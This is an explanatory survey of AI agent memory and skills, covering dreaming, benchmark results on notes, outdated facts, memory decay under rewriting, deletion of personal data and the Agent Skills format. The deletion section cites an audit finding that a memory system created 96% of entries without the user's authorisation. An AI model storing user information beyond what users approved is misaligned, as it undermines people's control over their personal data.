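The run writes its results to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. A person can then read the new files, edit or delete any of them, and switch future sessions to the new store. Dreaming is a human-directed extension, in the sense used earlier, if a person approves the new store first, and autonomous self-modification if a script switches the stores automatically. A full store could contain up to about 50 million tokens, so a thorough review may be impractical. A reviewer would probably compare the two stores and read only the changes.

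Dreaming can also move a note into the text that the harness loads at the start of every session. The agent then doesn't have to search for the note, or even know that it exists, but a wrong note also reaches every session. Dreaming therefore also keeps that text short by moving details into other files and linking to them. Claude Code similarly loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of MEMORY.md, the index file for its notes.

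### What memory added on database questions

When Anthropic launched memory stores, its public evidence was mostly customer testimonials. The Japanese company Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors, but Anthropic didn't say in the announcement what Rakuten had compared. The experiments of November 2026 are more informative, though Anthropic ran them on its own models and sells the features they test. Two detailed accounts of the results are *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, and Park's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), on the Korean PyTorch community's forum.

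The first experiment used Continual Learning Bench 1.0 (CL-Bench), which tests how well agents use memory over a long series of tasks. Claude had to answer questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it received the correct answer and could write a note for later. Each question began in a new session, and only the folder of notes carried over. Anthropic also tested the models without memory, and Park gives the average reward, the benchmark's score, for both conditions.

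| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

Each row compares the same model with and without memory, so the gain comes from memory. Without memory, Opus 5.5 scored 0.091 higher than Opus 5. Memory mattered more than the upgrade on this task, since Opus 5 with its notes easily beat Opus 5.5 without any. When both had notes, Opus 5.5's lead shrank to less than 0.02.

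The test favours memory because Claude learns the correct answer after every question. ACE's online editing helped with financial labels only when it received the correct answers. Many deployed agents rarely find out whether an answer was right, so they may gain much less from their notes than Claude did on CL-Bench.

The notes differed between models. 机器之心 describes a learning loop in which the agent records a mistake, suggests a cause, tests it and turns the result into a rule. Sonnet 4.6 stopped after the second step and left untested guesses scattered across files. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after the grader accepted them, and wrote a correction when it had been wrong. Opus 5 was the first to complete the loop, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also completed it. Most of Opus 5's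 entries contained a rule and the reason for trusting it, along with earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls.

### Telling a model what to save

Anthropic next tested whether instructions improve the notes. Scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 rose markedly when the models were told only that a memory folder was available. Anthropic then added specific rules one at a time and measured how much memory still helped. Both models lost most of the benefit when told to record only failures.

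The result makes sense given what Opus 5 had been saving. A confirmed answer or a working query can help with the next question, but the rule excludes both. A developer might well write such a rule, since learning from mistakes sounds like the purpose of the notes.

Sonnet 4.6 did need instructions. It often failed to open its notes, and it didn't test its explanations of what had gone wrong. When Anthropic told it to read its memory files before answering and then to check its hypotheses explicitly, its score almost doubled. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 5 read its notes first in nine out of ten cases without a reminder, while Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time. So newer models improve partly by using their existing notes more reliably, and a single line of instruction can get an older model to use its notes more often.

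Anthropic now tells its leading models only to save a note when someone asks or when something is clearly worth remembering, and otherwise to use their own judgement. This guideline is based on tests of a few rules with particular models, so it doesn't follow that every specific rule is harmful. A company may also have its own reasons to forbid certain notes, such as those containing customers' personal details.

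### Hundreds of files, and about ten

Pokémon Red, a 1996 video game, puts different demands on memory. The player crosses a large map, trains creatures and wins badges by beating the leaders of eight gyms, which takes many thousands of steps. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the much newer Claude Fable 5 each a folder to read and edit, and compared the folders after about 10,000 steps.

Sonnet 3.7 saved almost everything, making a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met. It had one badge and 413 files in 225 folders. Fable 5 had four badges and nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file called `global.md`.

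The larger collection hindered Sonnet 3.7 because the game kept changing. Its detailed records soon became outdated, and it spent more and more time sorting through them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

Fable 5 left out what the game already displays, such as the player's money and position. It used `global.md` for its current goals, its plans for the gyms and its own rules for using the folder. One of the two folders held directions for particular routes, and the other held what it had worked out about the game. For example, after it threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, and missed every time, it changed the timing of its button presses and caught the Magikarp at once. It then wrote a note telling itself to change the timing after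 three or more failures.

That rule may only record a coincidence, even though the note is well organised. Catching a creature is partly luck, so one success after seven failures is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

The comparison also can't show how much the notes contributed to the three extra badges. Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have played better even without notes. To separate the effect of the notes from that of the model, Anthropic would have to run each model without notes, as it did on CL-Bench, or give one model the other's folder. 机器之心 adds that Opus 5.5, which also kept a small set of notes and revised them as it played, finished the game. That shows a few notes can be enough for a very long task, but not how much they helped.

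### A wrong location

Anthropic used another Pokémon run to test whether dreaming corrects mistakes. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to pass through Mt. Moon, a cave system, from its western entrance to its eastern exit. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier route. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, as a landmark.

Claude wrote down that the Pokémon Center was east of Mt. Moon, when it was actually on the west side. When Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded that part of the journey as finished. A few steps later it fell off a ledge. The fall should have exposed the error, but the navigation tool didn't show the drop and Claude still relied on its note, so it decided that it had walked too far west.

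With the wrong note in place, Claude fell back to the earlier route three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop, but an automatic reply told it to continue. Claude retreated to Pewter City, which comes before the mountain, to heal and buy supplies, and never reached Cerulean City in that run.

Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the mistake. Claude compared its notes with the session records, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

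This test is more informative than the comparison between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5 because the model was the same and the notes differed. But it covers one mistake in one game, and Anthropic chose a case in which the records contained the answer. The mistake in Du's example, where an agent wrongly avoids a web service, would be harder to fix. Later transcripts would contain nothing to contradict the note, so dreaming could at best reveal that the original evidence was weak.

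### A wiki on top of search

Dreaming can also turn a large body of text into a new reference work. Anthropic tried this on internal documents from Stainless, a software company it acquired in May 2026. The collection had about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, hundreds of times more than Claude's context window can hold. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files and wrote a wiki of linked pages. They merged duplicate pages and checked statements against the original documents. Each session used a shared log to continue from the previous one.

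Anthropic asked Claude 25 questions about the collection and scored the answers by the share of grading criteria they met. With only the wiki, Claude met 13% of the criteria after two dreaming sessions and 48% after 128. With only a search tool, it met 53%, so even the finished wiki was less useful than search. Using both gave the best result, 61%, and saved about 20,000 tokens per question.

Opus 5 was the model throughout, so the eight-point gain over search alone came from the wiki. But the test had only 25 questions, and repeating it could give a noticeably different figure. Building the wiki also took a lot of computing. If each of the 128 sessions had used, say, a million tokens, Claude would have had to answer 6,400 questions before the wiki saved as much computing as it took to build. The wiki would be worthwhile only to a company that valued the better answers or asked a great many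 questions.

How much the wiki helps also depends on the kind of question. Anthropic ran further tests with merger documents and Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. In one test of 24 questions, over half required information from several files, and many required judgement or arithmetic. Claude scored 87% when it consulted the wiki and 73% with search alone. The wiki brought no clear benefit in another task, where Claude could find most of the required points by searching a single file.

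Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 KB into a wiki of 68 pages totalling 203 KB. 机器之心 compares the wiki to Jorge Luis Borges's fictional map, which is as big as the empire it depicts. A wiki helps by connecting or condensing its sources, and this one did not condense them.

Anthropic defines agent memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions, but other people wrote most of what went into the wikis in these tests. The results are therefore better evidence about organising documents in advance than about an agent learning from its own work.

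### A table with too many writers

Several agents spoiled one of the wikis by writing to it at the same time and overwriting each other's entries, an error called a lost update. The task simulated the purchase of a company, and Claude had to write a briefing from a batch of contracts. The briefing's quality depended heavily on describing each contract's terms correctly, but the instructions for building the wiki didn't mention that. The overwritten entries were in a shared table of contract terms, which also summarised some terms badly and omitted others. The briefing based on this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts on the grading list, or 72%.

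Anthropic then had Claude examine the failures, suggest changes to the instructions and rebuild the wiki. Claude worked out for itself that the contract terms mattered. Under its revised instructions, each contract got its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word instead of summarising them in a shared table. The next briefing covered more of the facts.

The revision changed several things at once, so it can't show how many of the 16 missing facts were lost to overwriting and how many to poor summaries. A hash check would have addressed only the overwriting. Giving each page one writer avoids conflicts without any check, but readers can no longer compare the same term across all the contracts in one place, which was the table's main advantage.

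## What happens when stored facts go out of date

A note can be correct when an agent saves it and false a month later because the team has changed its database or the user has moved. The memory store doesn't change when this happens, so the agent keeps retrieving the old note and acting on it. In 2026 several groups measured how much harm this does and tried ways of correcting or removing old entries.

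### A tool that stops working

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent must pick the right tool for each of 160 tasks. The task description doesn't reveal which tool is right, so the agent has to rely on what worked before. The tasks come in four phases of 40. The agent's stored experience stays correct through the first two. In the third, called full reversal, the tasks look the same, but the tool that used to work fails and another one is right. In the last phase, the old conditions return. A deterministic program stands in for the language model, so differences in score come from the memory alone. Zhou and colleagues ran the test 50 times with simulated tools and 50 times with real software libraries reading real files. The table gives the share of tasks solved during full reversal.

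| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Append-only (keeps everything) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Latest write only | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Clears its memory after failures | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% |

An agent with append-only memory solves about a third fewer tasks than it would with no memory. It finds an entry that matches the task exactly but specifies the wrong tool. Without memory, it falls back on a weak default that is right about three times in ten.

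Keeping only the latest write could not remove the outdated entry in this test, because the agent wrote an entry only after a success. Once the old tool stopped working, the agent followed the old entry, failed, and wrote nothing new, so the outdated entry was still the latest one. Du's agent is stuck in much the same way, because it wrongly avoids a web service and so never learns that the service works.

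Overwriting a stored fact works when someone tells the agent the new one, but it can fail when the agent has to discover the change through its own mistakes. On part of the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, where new facts arrive as plain statements, keeping the latest write gave 89.0% correct answers, the same as TEPA, while append-only memory gave 58.3%.

### How TEPA retires an entry

TEPA stores each entry under a key, which identifies what the entry is about. In the tool test, the key combines the kind of task, its domain and its input type, and the value is the tool that worked. When new evidence under the same key agrees with the entry, TEPA adds one to a count of support, s. When it disagrees, TEPA adds one to a count of conflicts, f. The entry's score is:

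q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA scores entries with the same formula that MEMCRYST uses to rank facts, but it removes an entry from search if the score, q, falls below 0.3 after at least five observations.

On its own, this rule would be slow to retire an entry with a long good record. After 30 confirmations, it would take 72 contradictions to push q below 0.3. TEPA therefore also retires an entry once there are at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34% of them support it. TEPA proposes a new value as a replacement only after three observations support it. The old entry moves to an archive, where people can inspect it and TEPA can restore it.

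A score of 95% means that the agent failed about two of the 40 tasks, mostly just after the switch. When Zhou and colleagues turned off retirement and left the rest of TEPA running, the score fell to 21.1%. If TEPA had matched append-only memory in the other phases, its 74-point lead during full reversal would have put it 18.5 points ahead over the whole run. It was 16.7 points ahead, so it must have done slightly worse in those phases, probably because it requires several observations before relying on a value.

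The method also needs good keys. Zhou and colleagues took the keys from a fixed scheme, and when they corrupted 20% of the keys, success during full reversal fell to 77.7%. On questions that require combining several facts, TEPA got 4% right and append-only memory got 8%. In a separate test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out new entries before using them did no better overall than using no memory.

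### Why an agent follows the old fact

Zhou and colleagues also state when memory becomes worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that the harness retrieves the outdated entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still correct. An append-only store does worse than an empty one if:

ξη > b

Searches tend to return outdated entries because they are on topic. A search for the user's address finds the old address as easily as the new one.

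*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives a rough estimate of η. Two models answered 74 questions whose answers had changed. For each question, they saw the newest answer and three unrelated statements. One of the unrelated statements was then replaced with the outdated answer. The prompt explained that later statements replace earlier ones, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the old answer. This puts η at about 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.12 for Qwen3-14B when both the old and new answers are in the prompt.

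Both are small models, and stronger ones may resist better. The facts were also odd, since in one case the old fact was that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and the new one was that Thomas Kyd did. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have given the old answer because they had learned it in training, rather than because it was older.

### One changed fact and the conclusions drawn from it

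Suppose an agent has stored the fact that a project uses PostgreSQL. Over several months, it has added three rules based on that fact: start the database server before the tests, treat a connection error as a sign that the server is down, and back up the data every night with PostgreSQL's export command. The team then moves to SQLite, which keeps the whole database in one file and has no server.

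The agent learns of the move and replaces the fact stored under "project database". The three conclusions it drew from the old fact are stored under other keys, such as "test procedure" and "backups", so the update doesn't conflict with them and they stay active. Starting an unneeded server only wastes time. The backup is worse, because if the old database still exists, the nightly export runs without an error and saves data that nobody has used since the move.

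*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when new information makes a stored fact out of date without mentioning it. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, asks for advice about a leg they broke playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's advice about commuting. Each of the 400 situations has three prompts: a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that wrongly assumes it does (a maintenance plan for the bike), and an ordinary request that depends on the change (a commute plan for this week).

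The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stronger models have come out since. Models without a memory system had the relevant messages in their context, so a failed search can't explain their errors. They often accepted the false assumption in the user's request.

### Whether a tidy folder helps

Many agents now have the tools to deal with old notes as a person might, by keeping the folder in order. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether this works, using long conversations and tasks in simulated physical environments. One agent filed incoming material in a tree of text files, another searched the files to answer questions, and a third carried out tasks whose records became skills. The comparison included stores that kept everything word for word and stores that the agent searched in small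 chunks.

Organising the stored material roughly halved the effort of finding things when there was a lot of it, but did not improve the answers of any agent tested. As the stores grew, the filing became less orderly under every managing agent except the strongest. Accumulated memory still helped every model, so keeping notes remains useful even if their filing should not be relied on.

*Librarian Agents* (Singh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that a model trained to reorganise document collections before any questions arrive achieved accuracy 33 points above the best alternative on 50 held-out research questions. But the model also writes new files that combine information from several documents, so the better answers may come from this new text rather than from the way the folders are arranged. The eight-point gain from Anthropic's wiki fits this explanation,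 since the wiki was new text too.

*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that require keeping a running count or tracking a changing state. An agent that only searched the chat history kept failing, even with a larger search budget, while agents that maintained organised notes did well. After thirty changes, no single old message contains the current total, so the agent has to work it out, either when saving the notes or when answering.

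More folders can make searching slower. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents needed 3 to 6 search steps in a single folder with descriptive file names, and 7 to 16 in folders nested ten levels deep with random names.

### When rewriting does the damage

Updating old notes usually means having a model rewrite them, which can spoil the notes even when the facts haven't changed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who are not the ACE team, showed this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 at once, it still solved every puzzle, but when it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds.

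Choosing puzzles that the model had just solved exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes were probably lucky. In a fairer repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

They also let four newer models manage their own memory freely, with permission to inspect, revise and delete any entry:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
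|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Each model's score rose and then fell. Part of each decline could be chance, because it is measured from the highest of several scores. Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished ten points below theirs.

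To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. It scored 43.2% when it could rewrite its entries as usual, 50.0% when it could only add entries, and 70.0% when it also couldn't see its earlier entries while writing. Keeping the raw records of past attempts, with no lessons, gave 76.6%. By these figures, hiding the earlier entries helped more than preventing rewriting, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step. A model that reads its own flawed lessons while writing new ones seems to repeat the flaws.

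Here the notes go wrong gradually, as the model merges lessons from different kinds of puzzle or drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. In the context collapse described earlier, a single rewrite discarded most of a document. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) tested another proposed explanation, that entries grow more alike until search can't tell them apart. Across 805 saved copies of memory stores, it found that the similarity of entries gave no usable warning of collapse.

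Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and only occasionally writing lessons from them. Dreaming is closer to this than updating after every task, because it goes back to the transcripts, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test dreaming.

### Deleting a fact and everything made from it

Researchers have paid much less attention to removing stored information than to collecting it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory, some under more than one topic. Of these, 269 covered retrieval, 200 writing, 127 updating, 66 forgetting, and 27 rollback, which means reversing what an agent did because of a bad record. These counts are estimates from one selection of papers, but the selection probably understates the gap because most of the search rounds looked specifically for work on control, deletion and recovery.

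Even systems that can forget often do so only partly. Some gradually lower an old entry's rank instead of deleting it, so a suitable query can still retrieve it. TEPA's archive keeps the full text of every retired entry, which helps with checking past decisions but doesn't satisfy someone who wants the information deleted.

Suppose the user with the broken leg asks the assistant to forget the injury. Deleting the original message is not enough, because the assistant has since mentioned the injury in a monthly summary and saved a separate note to book taxis until June. The search index would also still hold numerical encodings of all three texts.

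To delete the fact completely, the system would need a record of which earlier texts it used each time it wrote something. It could then follow those links from the message to the summary, the note, the index and any copies in other agents' stores, withdraw them all, and rebuild the summary from the remaining messages. It would also need to consider what a reader could still infer, since a note about taxis until June suggests an injury without naming one. Finally, it would have to check that the fact was gone. Ding and colleagues found no work that described this whole process for an agent's memory with proof that nothing remained.

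Summaries make deletion particularly hard because they often don't record their sources. If the system has also discarded the original messages, it can't rebuild the summary without the deleted fact, so the summary must be edited by hand or thrown away. Keeping the originals makes rebuilding possible and protects against faulty rewriting, but it leaves more copies of personal information to find. Audit logs create a sharper conflict, because a log that nobody can alter is good evidence of why an agent acted but also prevents anyone from removing a person's details.

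Users may not know what to ask the system to delete, either. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation. ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, past chats, files and data in connected apps separately, so deleting a memory can leave the original conversation in place. And if the assistant has already emailed a colleague about the injury, deleting the memory can't recall the email. At most, the system could use its records to find the email and tell the user about it.

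## Installed skills: the Agent Skills format and what skills add

A skill records how to do a kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or testing a particular project, whereas an agent's notes mostly record facts that came up during its work. Usually a person writes and installs the skill, but the agent decides when to use it. Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode can now all read skill folders in this format.

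### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and scripts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 767,000 published skills and found that 60% consisted of SKILL.md alone.

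Scripts save the model from rewriting the same code. In an example from Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), Claude kept writing the same Python script to apply the company's house style to slides, so its employees asked Claude to save the script as a tool for itself. The skill's notes on slides now include an instruction to run it.

Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* recommends creating a skill when a section of CLAUDE.md has grown from a fact into a procedure. A line about starting the database could stay in CLAUDE.md, but a twenty-step checklist for releasing a new version would work better as a skill, because most sessions don't involve a release.

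### Three stages of loading

The text of a skill reaches the model in stages, a design Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates it with a skill for PDF files. When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context. If the user then asks Claude to fill in a form, Claude judges that the PDF skill's description fits the request and reads all of `SKILL.md` with its shell tool. That file mentions two others, `reference.md` and `forms.md`. Claude opens `forms.md`, which explains how to fill in forms, and leaves `reference.md` unread.

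The PDF skill also includes a script that lists the fields in a form. Claude can run it without reading either the script or the PDF into its context, so only the list takes up space.

| What loads | What triggers it | Usual size |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description of every skill | The start of a session | 50 to 100 tokens each |
| Instructions in SKILL.md | The model judges that the description fits, or the user types the skill's name after a slash | 500 to 5,000 tokens |
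| Reference files | The instructions mention a file and the model opens it | 2,000 tokens or more |
| Output of a script | The model runs the script | Depends on the script |

Suppose a developer installs fifty skills, each with a description of 100 tokens and instructions of 5,000 tokens, the most that the standard recommends. Loading all the instructions would take 250,000 tokens, a quarter of a million-token context window. The descriptions take 5,000. With N skills installed, descriptions of d tokens and instructions of b tokens, a session that uses k skills costs:

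N·d + k·b

A session that uses two of the fifty skills therefore loads 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000 tokens. Most skills are much shorter than this example. The median SKILL.md in Li and colleagues' collection has about 1,200 tokens, so loading fifty skills of that length in full would take 60,000 tokens, while a session that uses two would take 7,400. The reduction applies to every call to the model.

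### When a skill never loads

This saving means that the model has to choose a skill before reading it. The first section described a skill that starts a project's database and runs its tests. If its description is "Helps with testing", the model has little reason to open it when a test fails with a refused connection. The description "Starts PostgreSQL and runs this project's tests; use before any test run or after a database connection error" would match both a planned test run and the refused connection. If the model doesn't open a skill, the skill's instructions have no effect, whereas a line in an instruction file always reaches the model, though the model may ignore it.

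A good description can also fail to reach the model. claudefa.st, a third-party guide to Claude Code, reports that version 2.1.129 limits the list of skills to 1% of the context window by default. If the list is longer, Claude Code drops the descriptions of the lowest-priority skills. A 200,000-token window has room for about twenty descriptions of 100 tokens each. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley reports having 84 skills installed and discovering by accident that five were reaching the model as names without descriptions. Their files contained good descriptions, and Claude Code had given no warning that it was dropping them.

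### How much skills help

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure what skills add. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, and each task has its own data, skills and automatic tests. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times without skills and three times with them, for 9,396 runs in total. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice that one applies.

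Skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All eighteen combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), where models have probably learned more of the procedures in training. In one task, the agent had to analyse hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the SEC, the US financial regulator. No run succeeded without skills, but 68.5% succeeded with a skill that explained the SEC's database, the format of the filings and how to compare two quarters.

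A typical user should expect a smaller gain than the benchmark's average. The reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises that average. They also chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on Li and colleagues' own 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general.

How much skills help also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck, since many runs fail after the agent has opened it. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be an exception. In their OpenHands tests, it opened a skill in 54% of its runs and succeeded in 68.7% of those. Its other runs must have succeeded about 34% of the time, the same as its score with no skills installed. In Google's own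 harness, Gemini CLI, it opened a skill in 90% of its runs and scored eight points higher overall. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks on which it opened a skill may have been easier.

Long skills helped least. Tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for those with fewer. But these comparisons are between different tasks, and a difficult task may need a long skill. A better test would be to rerun the same tasks with shorter skills.

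On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, so chance could explain much of it, but Li and colleagues found plausible causes in the records. Some skills led the agent to use a heavy optimisation method when a simple one would have worked, or software that it couldn't debug. They recommend that every skill state when it doesn't apply and offer a simpler alternative.

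### Skills that models wrote for themselves

Writing good skills takes time and expertise, so Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could write its own. In one session, they gave the agent the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and told it to write skills for this type of task but not to solve it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with those skills instead of the curated ones.

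| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Every agent scored 8 to 12 points lower with skills it had written itself than with no skills. To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small set of runs, chosen because the conditions differed sharply. In ten of twelve runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the skills. With Claude Code, both sessions ran within the same trial, and in one case writing the skill used up the run before the second session produced anything.

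When an agent did use its own skill, it could also follow a mistake that the skill stated as fact. In a task about a 3D scan, the self-written skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres and converted them, so the calculated mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against that assumption. But Li and colleagues later changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so this failure was partly due to the original test.

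A skill can't mislead an agent that never reads it, so the table measures the whole two-session procedure at least as much as the quality of the skills the models wrote. The size of the harm is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average in SkillsBench's original version of February 2026, which covered 86 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness. That result isn't directly comparable with the table's because the benchmark's tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of the current 87 tasks appear in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have since been modified.

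Neither version found a benefit. In the current version, the agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, unlike the systems in a later section that write skills from experience.

### Choosing from a large library

By April 2026, Li and colleagues had counted about two million published skills, including some duplicates. Anthropic says that an agent can have hundreds of skills installed without overwhelming its context. Even if that many fit, the agent still has the separate problem of choosing the right one.

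*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of skills remains when the agent has to choose which ones to use. The study used 84 SkillsBench tasks and a library of 34,198 skills from public repositories, and made the conditions more realistic step by step. The table gives the success rates of two models.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
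|---|---|---|
| The right skills, with an order to load them | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The right skills, but the agent decides | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| The right skills mixed with similar ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches the library, right skills included | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the library, right skills removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain fell from 20 points to 3. The largest drop, 7.7 points, came from adding similar skills, although the agent still had only five to choose from. Claude opened all the right skills in 49% of its runs when they were the only ones available, and in 31% when other skills were available too. A short list can therefore be hard to choose from if several descriptions look relevant. Qwen3.5 did slightly better with the extra skills, so differences of a couple of points in this table may be chance.

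A library of this size can't be listed in the context, because 34,000 descriptions at 100 tokens each would take 3.4 million tokens. The agent has to search it instead. When the harness used the task's description as the query, the top five results contained 47% of the right skills on average. When Claude wrote and refined its own queries, the top five contained 65.5%. Keyword search alone found 26.6%, even with Claude writing the queries, because the author of a skill and the person with the task often use different words. Liu and colleagues didn't test libraries of intermediate sizes, so their results don't show how many skills an agent can handle before its choices get worse.

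The agent can also repair skills after the search. It reads the task, makes a first attempt, and then merges the useful parts of what it found into a new skill. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the library contained the right skills. When it didn't, the score stayed about the same (37.9%, compared with 38.4%), so the extra attempt alone can't explain the improvement. The agent needed relevant material to work from. This method requires an additional attempt at every task. Improving each skill in advance, without knowledge of the task, avoids the extra attempt but raised Claude's score only to 42.0%.

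Often only part of a skill fits a given task. *SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides skills into smaller units, from overall strategies down to single actions. A checking step then keeps, splits, rewrites or skips each unit. On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks used to test MEMCRYST, this raised the success rate from 45.0% to 51.3%.

### Telling skills apart from memory

A skill can appear to add nothing when the agent's notes already contain the same procedure. Suppose an agent has worked out how to analyse a certain measurement and saved the steps. A skill with those steps will appear useless if installed now, but it might have helped a great deal before the agent had worked them out.

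Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *SkillBuffBench* to separate the two. It compares no skill, a skill chosen by a person, and a library the agent must choose from, each with memory off and on. It also runs every model in every harness. Most earlier studies paired a model with its maker's harness, so their results couldn't show whether the model or the harness caused a difference. With 4 harnesses, 11 models, 3 skill conditions, 2 memory settings, 4 tasks and 3 repeats, the experiment has 3,168 planned runs. The models include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which are much newer than those in SkillsBench.

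Dong and colleagues published the design in November 2026 while the runs were still going, so there are no results yet. The four tasks come from working scientists. In one, the agent has to determine a material's crystal structure from an X-ray pattern, and in another, the arrangement of cells in a microscope image. Scores run from 0 to 1, and on some tasks the correct answer can be that the data don't support a conclusion.

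More models and repeats can't make up for having only four tasks. If a skill raised the score by 40 points on one task and did nothing on the other three, the average gain would be 10 points, and nobody could tell which kind of task was typical. Dong and colleagues plan to add more tasks. Outsiders also can't check whether some of the skills give away the answers, because the collaborators who own them won't release the text.

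### Why skills need refitting

A skill is a folder, so it is easy to copy to another project, but it may not work there. Suppose a team that uses MySQL copies the skill that starts PostgreSQL and runs the tests. The team has to change the script, the instructions that explain its error messages, and the description. If the description still mentions only PostgreSQL, their agent may never open the skill, even if the script and instructions are correct.

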